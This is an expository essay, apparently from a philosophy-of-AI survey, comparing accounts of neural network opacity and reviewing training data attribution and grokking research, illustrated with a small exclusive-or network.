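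To illustrate run transparency, suppose a cosmic ray hits the memory chip while the network is processing (1,1) and flips the bit that stores the sign of $v_2$. The network then adds 2 instead of subtracting it and returns 4. The algorithm is still right and the file on disk still contains −2, so only knowledge of this particular execution would reveal the fault. On the input (1,0), the same flip would not have changed the output, because $h_2$ is 0. Creel gives the real case of telescopes that measure cosmic background radiation from balloons. Cosmic rays corrupt their data by flipping bits, so the experimenters use circuits that are less susceptible to flips and can repair those that occur.

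Creel's term "run" is easy to misread because engineers also speak of a "training run". She defines a run as one execution of a program. For a finished network, that is one forward pass on one machine, during which the weights are supposed to stay fixed. A complete log of that pass would contain no more information about where the weights came from than the file does. Training is also an execution of a program, so one could seek run transparency about it too, but that would be knowledge of a different run with different inputs.

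Creel is looser about this in one example. Google's DeepDream tool produces pictures of what an image-recognition network associates with a label. Researchers started from random noise and repeatedly used the network to determine which of two small changes looked more like, say, a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data. Under her definition, though, the training pictures are inputs to the training run, not to any later run that classifies a new photograph. The researchers used the trained weights to get evidence about the earlier training process.

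### Why one kind of transparency does not bring the others

According to Creel, a person can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the other two, partly because the same algorithm can be written in many ways. Knowing the algorithm therefore does not reveal the code or the mistakes in it. For example, when a team compared the results of CLASS and CAMB, two standard software packages for the same cosmological calculations, it found previously unknown coding errors.

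Conversely, people can read code and still not know what algorithm it implements. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work for no principled reason, and these can change what the whole program computes. Genetic programming is a more extreme case. It randomly swaps and mutates pieces of programs and keeps the programs that perform best, so people may know the general class of the winning algorithm but not the algorithm itself. Someone with a trained network's weights could likewise trace each unit's response to a photograph and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed.

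Finally, the algorithm and code together do not determine what happens in a run. Besides flipped bits, Creel gives the example of risk scores that courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. Many of these scores depend on the number of prior arrests. If the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the scores reflect that difference, and nobody can find it by reading the algorithm or the code.

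The second of these separations seems less clean than the others. Creel says that structural transparency requires not only being able to read the code but understanding how it brings about the result. It's hard to see how anyone could know how a program realizes an algorithm without knowing which algorithm that is. A person can trace every unit of a trained network without knowing its algorithm, but tracing the calculation is weaker than structural transparency, so the network remains opaque to them both structurally and functionally.

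Language models are only partly transparent under Creel's scheme. Functional transparency covers both the algorithm that guides learning and the one the network learns, and people know the first much better than the second. Engineers also understand the program that multiplies the weights. Run transparency for a single answer depends on good records of the exact prompt, the weights used, the hardware and, if the system picks tokens partly at random, the random numbers. But a developer with all these records could still be unable to say why the model gave that answer.

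Creel concludes that partial transparency is useful in practice if it suits the task. Her example is LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It fits a simple linear formula to a classifier's behaviour near one input. For a diagnosis of flu, it might report that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue counted most.

The exclusive-or network makes it easy to see what such a formula leaves out. For inputs near (1,1), the network's output is exactly

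$$y = 2 - x_1 - x_2$$

so a method of this kind would report that each input counts against the output. The formula is also right for (0,1) and (1,0). For (0,0) it gives 2 instead of 0, because when the sum is below 1, raising an input raises the output. Nor does it contain anything that corresponds to the two hidden units.

Creel accepts that the original diagnostic system never builds a linear formula. She still counts LIME as providing a type of functional transparency for that one decision, which may help a doctor more than a list of unit activations would. Beisbart and Räz cite a less favourable view from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote that post-hoc explanations of black-box models are often unreliable and can mislead. The formula above can help or mislead its reader, depending on whether the reader expects it to hold for (0,0).

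### Different elements for different people

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019, printed in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2021) bases its account on differences in what people need to know about a system. The doctor who uses a diagnostic system, for example, needs to know different things from the person who maintains it. Zednik quotes Humphreys's definition but replaces "process" with "[system]", so that the definition also applies to a network that nobody is running. An element of a system may be a step from input to output, or a momentary state-transition as the system changes over time. An element is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another element or the final output.

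In the exclusive-or network, one such transition is the step from the activations (2, 1) to the output 0. The change in $v_1$ from 1 to 0.9 during training is another, if "the system's overall evolution over time" includes training. Zednik's wording allows this, though most of the discussion concerns how a finished system turns inputs into outputs.

The elements that matter depend on the person's role. Zednik takes a list of six roles from Tomsett and colleagues and illustrates it with a bank's system for estimating the risk of a loan. The teller who enters an applicant's details must know what type of value the income field takes and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system must be able to identify and change the variables between input and output, whether parameters or higher-level representations. The list also includes the employees who decide on the loan, the applicant,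 the earlier customers whose data trained the system, and the examiners who check it for compliance.

Zednik connects these roles with the work of the vision researcher David Marr, who distinguished several levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. In Zednik's version, people may ask what a program does, and why, how and where it does it. An explanation can be physical, mathematical or in terms of reasons, and Zednik regards all three as legitimate, though not equally useful to everyone. Someone who wants to use the exclusive-or network as a component needs only its four outputs, but someone who wants to repair it needs to know about $h_2$. A language model has many more kinds of user, most of whom would gain nothing from seeing its weights.

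Tying relevance to roles partly answers Beisbart's worry that a process would stop being opaque to anybody who did not care how it worked. An engineer who does not care how the process works still lacks knowledge that the job requires. The loan applicant is a harder case, because applying for a loan requires no knowledge of the risk model. If applicants ought to know something about the model, it must be for another reason, such as the rights under European data protection law that Zednik mentions.

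Greif also denies that transparency is a fixed property of an algorithm, but he puts the most weight on the purpose of the modelling. In the hydraulic computer that the economist Phillips described in 1950, pipes and valves stood for parts of a national economy, and this correspondence made the machine useful for understanding the economy. Greif then compares two modern approaches descended from early neural networks, predictive processing and deep learning. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Its supporters intend the parts of their models to correspond to what happens in the brain. Engineers usually build deep networks to perform a task well, and the parts of these networks need not correspond to anything outside them.

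On this view, the exclusive-or network is easy to understand partly because Jurafsky and Martin use it to show what a hidden layer is for. Most language models have no comparable purpose behind their individual units. A purpose alone, though, does not make a network easy to understand. A linguist who decided to treat Qwen3.8-27B as a model of human language would have a reason to look for correspondences, but the decision would not make any unit easier to interpret.

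### Access, link and meaning

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine report a case that fits Greif's view well. Most computer scientists regard rule-based programs as transparent and deep networks as black boxes. In research on human vision the ranking is reversed, because researchers can use a network to show how a somewhat brain-like architecture might produce what the rules only describe. They find the lists by Burrell and Creel too coarse, because both focus on a system's inner workings and omit, for example, the quality and format of what it learns from data. Facchini and Termine distinguish access opacity, link opacity and semantic opacity.

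A system is access-opaque to people who cannot work out where its relevant elements are or what role they play. Facchini and Termine look for this opacity separately in the training sample, the training engine (the procedures by which the system learns) and the learned model. For the exclusive-or network, the sample is four rows of a table, the engine is one update rule and the model is eight numbers. A language model's training sample is too large for anyone to check by reading. Facchini and Termine warn that preparing data for a network can turn it into a format that people cannot read or convert back. This matters less for language models, because software can usually turn tokens back into text.

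They then describe the training engine and the learned model at five levels, from a general specification of the functions each computes down to its execution on hardware. A molecular biologist who uses a model to predict cancer may need only the top level, while a computer scientist who checks its reliability may need the algorithm, the program and even the hardware. An artifact is opaque to people who have limited access to the levels that suit their background and purposes.

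Link opacity concerns the relation between a model and what it models. Suppose that the two inputs of the exclusive-or network are the positions of the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, and that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. The network predicts perfectly whether the lamp is on, and we can inspect every part of it. But it contains nothing about the wiring, so an electrician could not use it to find out what would happen if someone cut a wire. The network would therefore be opaque as a model of the lamp, even though its calculation is transparent.

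Facchini and Termine divide link opacity according to whether causes, mechanisms or laws are missing. They argue that machine learning systems typically find correlations and lack the imagination to form hypotheses that go beyond the data. This was a generalization about the systems of the time, and a language model can now write a causal hypothesis when asked. But stating one does not show that the model's weights represent the mechanism, so the distinction remains useful.

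Semantic opacity concerns meaning and has two forms. Content opacity prevents people from interpreting the information a model stores, and inferential opacity prevents them from interpreting the steps by which it uses that information. In a rule-based system, each symbol can stand for something in the world. According to Facchini and Termine, the parameters of a deep network have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that make the prediction error small. The weight of 0.9 is a simple example. The two forms of semantic opacity come close to the distinction between state and process, although Facchini and Termine do not put it that way.

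They regard the three main forms as logically independent, but add that one can cause another. For instance, scientists who cannot interpret a learned model will have trouble saying how it relates to the phenomenon they want to understand.

Philosophers have continued to work on what the opacity of neural networks consists in. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks 2025), published in *Minds and Machines*, cites Burrell, Creel, Zednik and Zerilli, along with studies of the internal circuits of language models.

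### The accounts compared

The table classifies each account by what a person has to understand. Most of the writers did not use the terms "state" and "process" this way, so the third column is an interpretation.

| Account | What a person has to know | State or process | Exclusive-or network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell: secrecy | Whatever the owner withholds | Either | Clear once the owner publishes it | Weights may be public and training private |
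| Burrell: skills | How to read the system | Either | A textbook is enough | Experts can read the code |
| Burrell: scale | How the algorithm works at full size | Mostly process | No difficulty | Opaque |
| Lipton: simulatability | Every calculation behind a prediction | Process: computing an output | Passes | Fails |
| Lipton: decomposability | An explanation of each part | Mostly state | Passes as designed, doubtful after training | Fails |
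| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | How the learning algorithm works | Process: training, as a general rule | Passes | Passes in outline |
| Zerilli | The whole model, at once or stepwise | Either | Both ways | Stepwise only, in small stretches |
| Creel: functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | Process, as a general rule | Clear | Learning algorithm clear, learned one mostly not |
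| Creel: structural | How the code carries it out | Both | Clear | Code readable, effect of the weights unclear |
| Creel: run | What happened in one execution | One process and the states in it | Clear with a log | Possible with full records |
| Zednik | Elements that explain the output, given one's role | Either | Depends on the role | Depends on the role |
| Greif | Elements that matter for the model's purpose | Either | Clear as a teaching example | Unclear as a model of language |
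| Facchini and Termine: access | Where elements are and what they do | Both | Clear | Mostly opaque |
| Facchini and Termine: link | How the model relates to a phenomenon | Neither: a relation to the world | Opaque for the staircase lamp | Depends on the phenomenon |
| Facchini and Termine: content | What the stored information means | State | Clear as designed | Mostly opaque |
| Facchini and Termine: inference | What the steps mean | Process: computing an output | Clear as designed | Mostly opaque |

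Most of the processes in the third column are computations of an output. Where training appears, it is mainly as a learning algorithm or a set of data. Beisbart and Räz point out that humans also cannot follow the computations of the training phase within a reasonable time. Facchini and Termine's scheme can include these computations, because its lowest level is execution on hardware and they apply the scheme to the training engine as well as to the learned model. But they do not discuss what a person would have to know about how training actually proceeded.

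## How a network decides and how it was trained: two kinds of opacity told apart, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 the philosopher of science Florian Boge separated the opacity of a deep network's training from the opacity of what it learned. The first, which he called h-opacity, is not knowing how the network automatically changes the function it computes in response to data. The second, w-opacity, is not knowing which features of the data its success depends on.

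Boge considers h-opacity an old problem, because the algorithm that trains a network is too complex for people to follow, just as a simulation's algorithm is. He thinks w-opacity is new, because a network starts from data and may learn a pattern that nobody has described. Scientists who write a simulation start by describing what they want to simulate, so whatever makes the simulation succeed is somewhere in what they wrote.

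His main example is a 2014 test by Baldi and colleagues on simulated particle collisions. Physicists usually give a classifier extra quantities calculated from the recorded tracks, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. Shallow networks and decision trees did much worse without these quantities. A deep network beat them using the basic measurements alone, and adding the calculated quantities improved it only slightly. Baldi and colleagues concluded that it had learned the same information on its own.

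To show that the two dimensions are independent, Boge cites two studies that each address one and ignore the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct output as training went on. They used patterns of dots on a sphere because what the network was learning did not matter to them. Chang and colleagues, who were not concerned with the course of training, erased single physical quantities from their data and measured how much worse a network became at recognising a hypothetical new particle. Erasing the mass was enough to make the network useless for one version of the particle, but for another they also had to erase a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off.

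Chang and colleagues could do this only because they already had a list of quantities to erase. Boge worries about research where nobody has such a list and a network might pick out traces of something physicists have no concept for.

Boge ties both h-opacity and w-opacity to the process of learning, so the distinction between them does not match the one between process and state. People may fail to see how learning proceeds (h-opacity) or what about the data drives it (w-opacity).

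### A test for sources of opacity

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, instead distinguishes inference-opacity from training-opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives output $y$ for input $x$. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, on inspection, how in general its parameters resulted from its training data. A doctor can likewise justify a cancer diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

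Duede and Davey call training transparent because its rules are public, but training-opacity concerns how a particular set of weights came from a particular dataset. Søgaard regards his distinction as only loosely related to Boge's. If w-opacity is unique to deep networks, as Boge claims, it cannot be the same as inference-opacity, which people also attribute to other methods.

Søgaard wants to know which properties of networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity. He takes a small, transparent model, adds a property and checks whether the result is opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network is a poor test, because the network may stay opaque for other reasons even if that property is enough to cause opacity by itself.

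He uses two kinds of model, decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules. His example returns 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is exclusive-or applied to "red" and "box". A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class to estimate probabilities, then combines them as if the features were independent. The order of the training data does not affect the counts.

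| Property | What it means | Transparent model that has it | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | None: a huge Naive Bayes model is inference-opaque | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary smoothly | Small Naive Bayes model | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output is not a weighted sum of inputs | Small decision tree | No | No |
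| Instrumentality | Parameters have no assigned meaning | Small tree with a node for a combined variable | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training proceeds batch by batch | None for training: even a two-parameter network is training-opaque | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

To illustrate the effect of size, Søgaard imagines a classifier of film reviews. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review might contain eight and four. A person can still explain the second result by saying that the eight positive words outweigh the four negative ones. This sort of explanation stops working when reviews contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory. But each parameter is still easy to calculate from the training data, so the model does not become training-opaque.

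This result probably needs a qualification, because people have trouble with a large number of parameters only when there is no shorter description of them. A linear model that averages a million thermometer readings has a million weights, but they are all equal, so anyone can explain its output. Søgaard touches on the harder case when he notes that many problems have no solution that uses only a few variables.

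Boge's treatment of instrumentality is the most disputable part of his argument. He compares a hidden unit to mass, which combines volume and density, and says that a decision tree with a node for mass would still be transparent. But people already have the concept of mass, so a harder test would be a node for 0.9 times the volume minus 1.55 times the density. A person could trace this small tree too, so it would still be transparent if saying why it gives an output only means tracing the calculation. That verdict is less secure if the person has to make sense of the calculation, which is closer to what Boge cares about.

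Søgaard argues against the idea that networks are opaque because they have all five properties at once. He points out that some networks lack nonlinear functions and others use only binary weights. Online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn as data arrive, are instrumental and incremental, yet he considers small ones inference-transparent. He has found no small model that is inference-opaque and suggests that none exists, although he does not claim to have proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

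Søgaard uses similar reasoning against Zerilli, who holds that a linear model can be inspected even when it is too large for a person to contemplate at once, whereas a deep network can be neither inspected nor contemplated at once. Søgaard's example is a small Naive Bayes model with an added rule that returns "confident" if the model's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combination is nonlinear, but anyone can understand it. This refutes Zerilli only if he thinks that linearity is necessary for inspection. In the passage Søgaard quotes, Zerilli says that linearity is sufficient, and he even counts long rule lists among models of intermediate difficulty.

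The second objection is stronger. Researchers can generally rewrite a deep network as a decision tree, so if networks are beyond inspection in principle, some decision trees must be too. The natural reply is that small trees are easy to inspect and enormous ones are not, but that makes size the deciding factor again.

### The order of the examples

Incremental training is a problem because, as with the exclusive-or network, the order of two training steps can change the final weights. The table shows both orders, starting from $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = -1.5$, again with a learning rate of 0.1.

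| Order | $(v_1, v_2)$ after the first step | $(v_1, v_2)$ after the second step | Loss summed over all four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), then (1,0) | (0.90, −1.55) | (0.91, −1.55) | 0.0446 |
| (1,0), then (1,1) | (1.00, −1.50) | (0.90, −1.55) | 0.0413 |

When (1,0) comes first, it changes nothing because the network already gets it right, so deleting it from the training data would leave the final weights the same. When (1,0) comes second, the step on (1,1) has just lowered the network's output for (1,0) to 0.9, so training on (1,0) pulls $v_1$ back up. The example therefore influenced only one of the networks, although both started from the same weights and trained on the same data.

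Someone who knows the starting weights, the learning rate and both examples can work out the order by trying both orders and comparing $v_1$. With 20 examples, there would be about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders to try. Søgaard says that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because developers either do not store the random order of the data or delete it afterwards.

Anyone with a log of the two training steps can fully explain why $v_1$ is 0.91, even though the training was incremental. So incremental training seems to be enough for training-opacity only when the record is missing or too long to follow. Søgaard comes close to this view later, when he writes that what led a network to its function is accessible with the training history but not without it.

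His exception for training that reaches the same result in any order also applies here. ID5R, which learns decision trees incrementally, produces the same tree from the same examples in any order. In the exclusive-or network, if only the two output weights change, 300 passes through the two examples in either order bring the weights to within 0.01 of (1, −2). If the hidden weights change too, the order can affect which weights training reaches, because many sets of weights compute exclusive-or.

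### Two identical networks with different histories

Søgaard also argues that training history cannot affect inference-opacity. Suppose network A reaches its weights through training. Developers usually start from random weights, so another network, B, could start with exactly A's weights and never see any data. This is possible but very unlikely. If the eight numbers of the exclusive-or network had 16 bits each and every combination were equally likely, the odds would be about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$. A and B would then do the same calculation on every input, so experts would find their decisions equally hard to explain.

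How much the duplicate argument shows about the importance of history depends on what one claims for history. The argument counts directly against the strongest claim, that history is part of understanding a network's present state. Someone who knows what every unit of B does also knows what every unit of A does, since A's past adds nothing to what its units do now.

The argument does not rule out the weaker claim that a network's history is evidence about its present state. Someone may use A's training records to work out what a unit does, and the finding will also be true of B. Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity does not take this possibility into account, because it concerns what experts can say on inspection. Training records can also mislead. In the first step on (1,1), $v_1$ moves twice as far as $v_2$, so a reader might wrongly conclude that $v_1$ was the faulty weight. Researchers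 have since run experiments on how much records help in practice.

History can also explain why this network arose and not another, which is a separate question. A got its weights because gradient descent reduced its errors on certain examples, and B got them by luck. The duplicate argument depends on this difference, so it can hardly show that the question isn't real. The question also matters in practice, because a developer who wants to know whether a second training run is likely to repeat a fault needs to know how the fault arose.

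Some philosophers could still defend the strongest claim. On etiological accounts of function, which Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed, a part's function depends on why it is there. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts to survive. Something that came together by accident and happened to pump blood would not have that function. Network B is like Swampman, a person in Donald Davidson's thought experiment whom lightning creates by chance as an exact physical copy of Davidson.

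On such an account, the hidden unit $h_2$ in the trained network A might have the function of cancelling $h_1$, because training adjusted its weight to do so, while the same unit in B would merely cancel $h_1$. This difference matters most for mistakes. A value of −1.5 for $v_2$ is a mistake only if the network is supposed to compute exclusive-or, and the weights don't determine whether it is. The training targets could determine this for A, but for B it would have to depend on someone's purpose in using the network. If what a unit represents also depends on its function, as Millikan holds, fully understanding what A's parts represent would include knowing some of A's history.

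There are two reasons for caution. Robert Cummins defines a part's function as its contribution to what the whole system can do, and by that definition A and B have all the same functions. Gradient descent also may not resemble natural selection closely enough, because it adjusts one network instead of choosing among many, and in the example it moved $v_1$ away from the value that exclusive-or needs.

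Either way, the output of 0.5 for (1,1) depends only on the weights and the input. So the duplicate argument works for inference-opacity as Søgaard defines it, but not for what a unit represents if representation depends on origin.

### How much there is to know about a training run

Søgaard expects training-opacity to be harder to reduce than inference-opacity. One can reduce inference-opacity by approximating a network with a smaller one, but this loses some accuracy, and removing 95% of a million-parameter network's parameters still leaves 50,000. He thinks reducing training-opacity requires the complete training history. He estimates that this means summarizing at least $m \times n^2$ interactions for $n$ parameters and $m$ batches of data, which he equates with the number of updates to the $n$ parameters.

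That number is only $m \times n$, since each of the $m$ updates changes each parameter at most once. The square makes sense only if one counts how each parameter's change depends on the current value of every parameter. For the output weights of the exclusive-or network, where $\Delta v_i$ is the change in $v_i$, this dependence is:

$$\frac{\partial\, \Delta v_i}{\partial v_j} = -\eta\, h_i h_j$$

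With two weights and two steps, a record has 2 × 2 = 4 values after the starting ones, and there are 2 × 2² = 8 possible dependencies, four at each step. In the step on (1,1), all four are nonzero. In the step on (1,0), only one is nonzero, because $h_2$ is 0. So $m \times n^2$ is an upper limit on the number of dependencies, not a minimum for the history.

With a million parameters and a million batches, the two estimates are $10^{12}$ and $10^{18}$. Even by the smaller formula, storing the full history of a large model is impractical. A million updates to 27 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would fill 54 petabytes. Developers could instead keep the starting weights, the code and the exact order of the data, and recompute any step, provided the hardware gives the same results each time. Someone would still have to interpret the history this preserves.

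Søgaard suggests predicting the final parameters from a few dozen characteristics of the dataset. He concedes that this skips the steps of training and that the resulting model may still be too large to understand.

He nevertheless considers networks less opaque than people. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she gives the same diagnosis to another man with bushy eyebrows, she may not know whether his eyebrows swayed her, and she may have forgotten the earlier patients. A developer, by contrast, can print out a network's calculations and could have kept its training history. But this mostly compares how much of each process people can record, and a doctor's colleagues may understand her reasoning quite well without a record of her neurons.

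### Tracing a decision to its training data

People who ask about training often want something smaller than the whole history. They want to know which examples are responsible for a particular output. Methods that try to answer this are called training data attribution, and influence functions are among the best known. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep networks in 2017. The aim is to estimate how the loss on a query $z'$ would change if someone removed the training example $z$ and trained the network again:

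$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i, \theta^*)$$

In this formula, $\theta^*$ stands for the final parameters, $n$ for the number of training examples, and $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient of the loss. $H$, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. A positive score means that removing $z$ should increase the loss on $z'$, so $z$ was helpful.

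The exclusive-or network trained on (1,1) and then on (1,0). Without (1,0), its loss on (1,1) would have been about 0.031 instead of 0.036. The formula, applied to the two output weights, gives this pair a score of exactly 0. Two weights can fit both examples perfectly, so after enough training neither example would affect the answer to the other. The score is therefore correct for a fully trained network, but not for this one, which took only two training steps.

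Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the influence-function formula assumes a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that neural networks usually violate this assumption. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticises influence functions for using only the final model, which leaves out how each example affected the updates during training. Influence functions also cannot separate the effects of pretraining, the long first phase of training, from those of later fine-tuning.

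Søgaard calls attributions to training data generally unreliable, based on an experiment in K and Søgaard's *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021). The experiment used small networks that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, or As from Bs. K and Søgaard trained pairs of networks that differed in only one respect and compared the scores of all the training examples. When only the random starting weights differed, the average correlation between influence-function scores was 0.02 for digits and 0.00 for letters. When only the order of the data differed, it was 0.07 and 0.005.

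Removing an example and retraining, the gold standard for these scores, was hardly more stable. For digits, its scores had a correlation of 0.04 between runs with different starting weights and 0.11 between runs with different orders of the training data. TraceIn, a method that compares gradients at checkpoints saved during training, reached 0.78 and 0.85. But stable scores were not always accurate, as some of the most stable methods were the worst at finding training examples that K and Søgaard had deliberately corrupted.

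They also object to scoring examples one at a time. In the exclusive-or network, (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden activations. After removing one of them, the other still brings $v_1$ back to 1, but without both, $v_1$ settles at 0.8. Each example looks dispensable by itself, although the network needs at least one of them.

Since 2025, researchers have dealt with the randomness in two opposite ways. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the error of any prediction into two parts. With $f(w)$ for the result of training on dataset $w$ and $\hat f(w)$ for the prediction:

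$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)]$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training. For instance, if both orders in the exclusive-or example are equally likely, the best prediction for $v_1$ is 0.905, which will always be off by 0.005.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They calculate the influence of each example by working back through the training steps. To test the method, they removed random 1% portions of the data, retrained the models and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning a language model with about two billion parameters, where existing methods did no better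 than guessing. The method needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. It is also hard to use for many queries, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues did not test it. Even so, the results are good evidence that people can remove part of training-opacity if they can reproduce the training run.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for the randomness of training by trying to predict how the whole distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. Some training examples drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its average. A developer choosing data for the next model needs this kind of prediction, but an average over other possible models is little help to someone wronged by a released model, who needs to know about that particular one.

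People outside the developer's company often have only the final weights. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) uses further training of the finished model as the gold standard for data attribution in this situation. On a collection of film reviews, the same two training examples were the most influential for almost all the test cases examined. That result may be correct, but it does little to explain why the model judged one review differently from another.

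For language models, Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most direct check in 2026. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text after removing all the sentences they could find with a certain property. They then kept the test items that only the first model got right. A good tracing method should link its correct answers on these items to the removed sentences. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text.

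For constructions such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search got 100%. Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, the best result was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

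Removing the supporting sentences from that model's training text lowered its accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that had originally had enough support there. If a model can learn a fact without the sentences that state it, there may be no short list of training examples responsible for that fact. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed per model, so it is unclear how much another training run would change the results.

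Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Some used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, and methods of different types agreed little. This is less surprising if they measure different things, because a training text similar to the case being explained need not be the one that changed the weights.

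Retraining can show which texts affected a model, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions this way.

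## What records of training have shown about trained networks, 2022 to 2026

Besides the training data, developers often save checkpoints during training, and researchers can examine these with the same tools they use on the finished network. With enough resources, they can also retrain the network with one thing changed. Several groups have done this since 2022, mostly with networks small enough that they could check their findings.

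### A network that generalised late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. One table contained division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. The network trained on half of this table and got nearly all of those examples right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made hardly any progress for 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking".

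Someone who tested the network after 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that it had memorised its examples and learned nothing general. They could not have predicted the later generalisation from training accuracy, which was already close to perfect. The time networks took to generalise also depended heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations, networks trained on 25–30% of the table took 40–50% longer to generalise for every 1% of the data that Power and colleagues removed.

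Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, which the network soon memorised. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it abruptly began getting nearly all the other sums right.

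The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. A clock face with 12 numbers is enough to show how. To add 9 and 5, place each number on the circle, 30° per hour, which gives $A = 270°$ and $B = 150°$. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

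$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = (-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 is 2 on a clock. The network gives every possible answer, with angle $C$, a score of $\cos(A+B-C)$ and picks the answer with the highest score, rather than reading off the angle. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

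One circle is not enough for 113 numbers, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses five circles, which they call its key frequencies. The steps from one number to the next on these circles are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while an answer that is off by one scores about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, respectively. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by one totals about −1.97.

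Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the calculation. Removing any one key frequency made the loss much worse, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%. They achieved this very good synchronic transparency from the final parameter state alone.

They went back to the checkpoints only after this. For each one, they calculated a "restricted loss", using only the five frequencies of the finished network, and an "excluded loss", which is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed.

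| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network does not depend on the five frequencies, so removing them does no harm. In the second, it relies on them more and more but still scores poorly on unseen sums. Test accuracy jumps in the third phase, when weight decay (a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training) removes what the network had memorised. The network has already learned the general method by then, so the jump comes at the end of a gradual change.

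The final weights could not have revealed this order of events. The earlier checkpoints alone would hardly have revealed it either, because both measures depend on knowing which five frequencies to keep or remove, and a researcher at epoch 5,000 would not have known them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as typical, since researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. In this case, researchers used their understanding of the network's final state to understand its training process.

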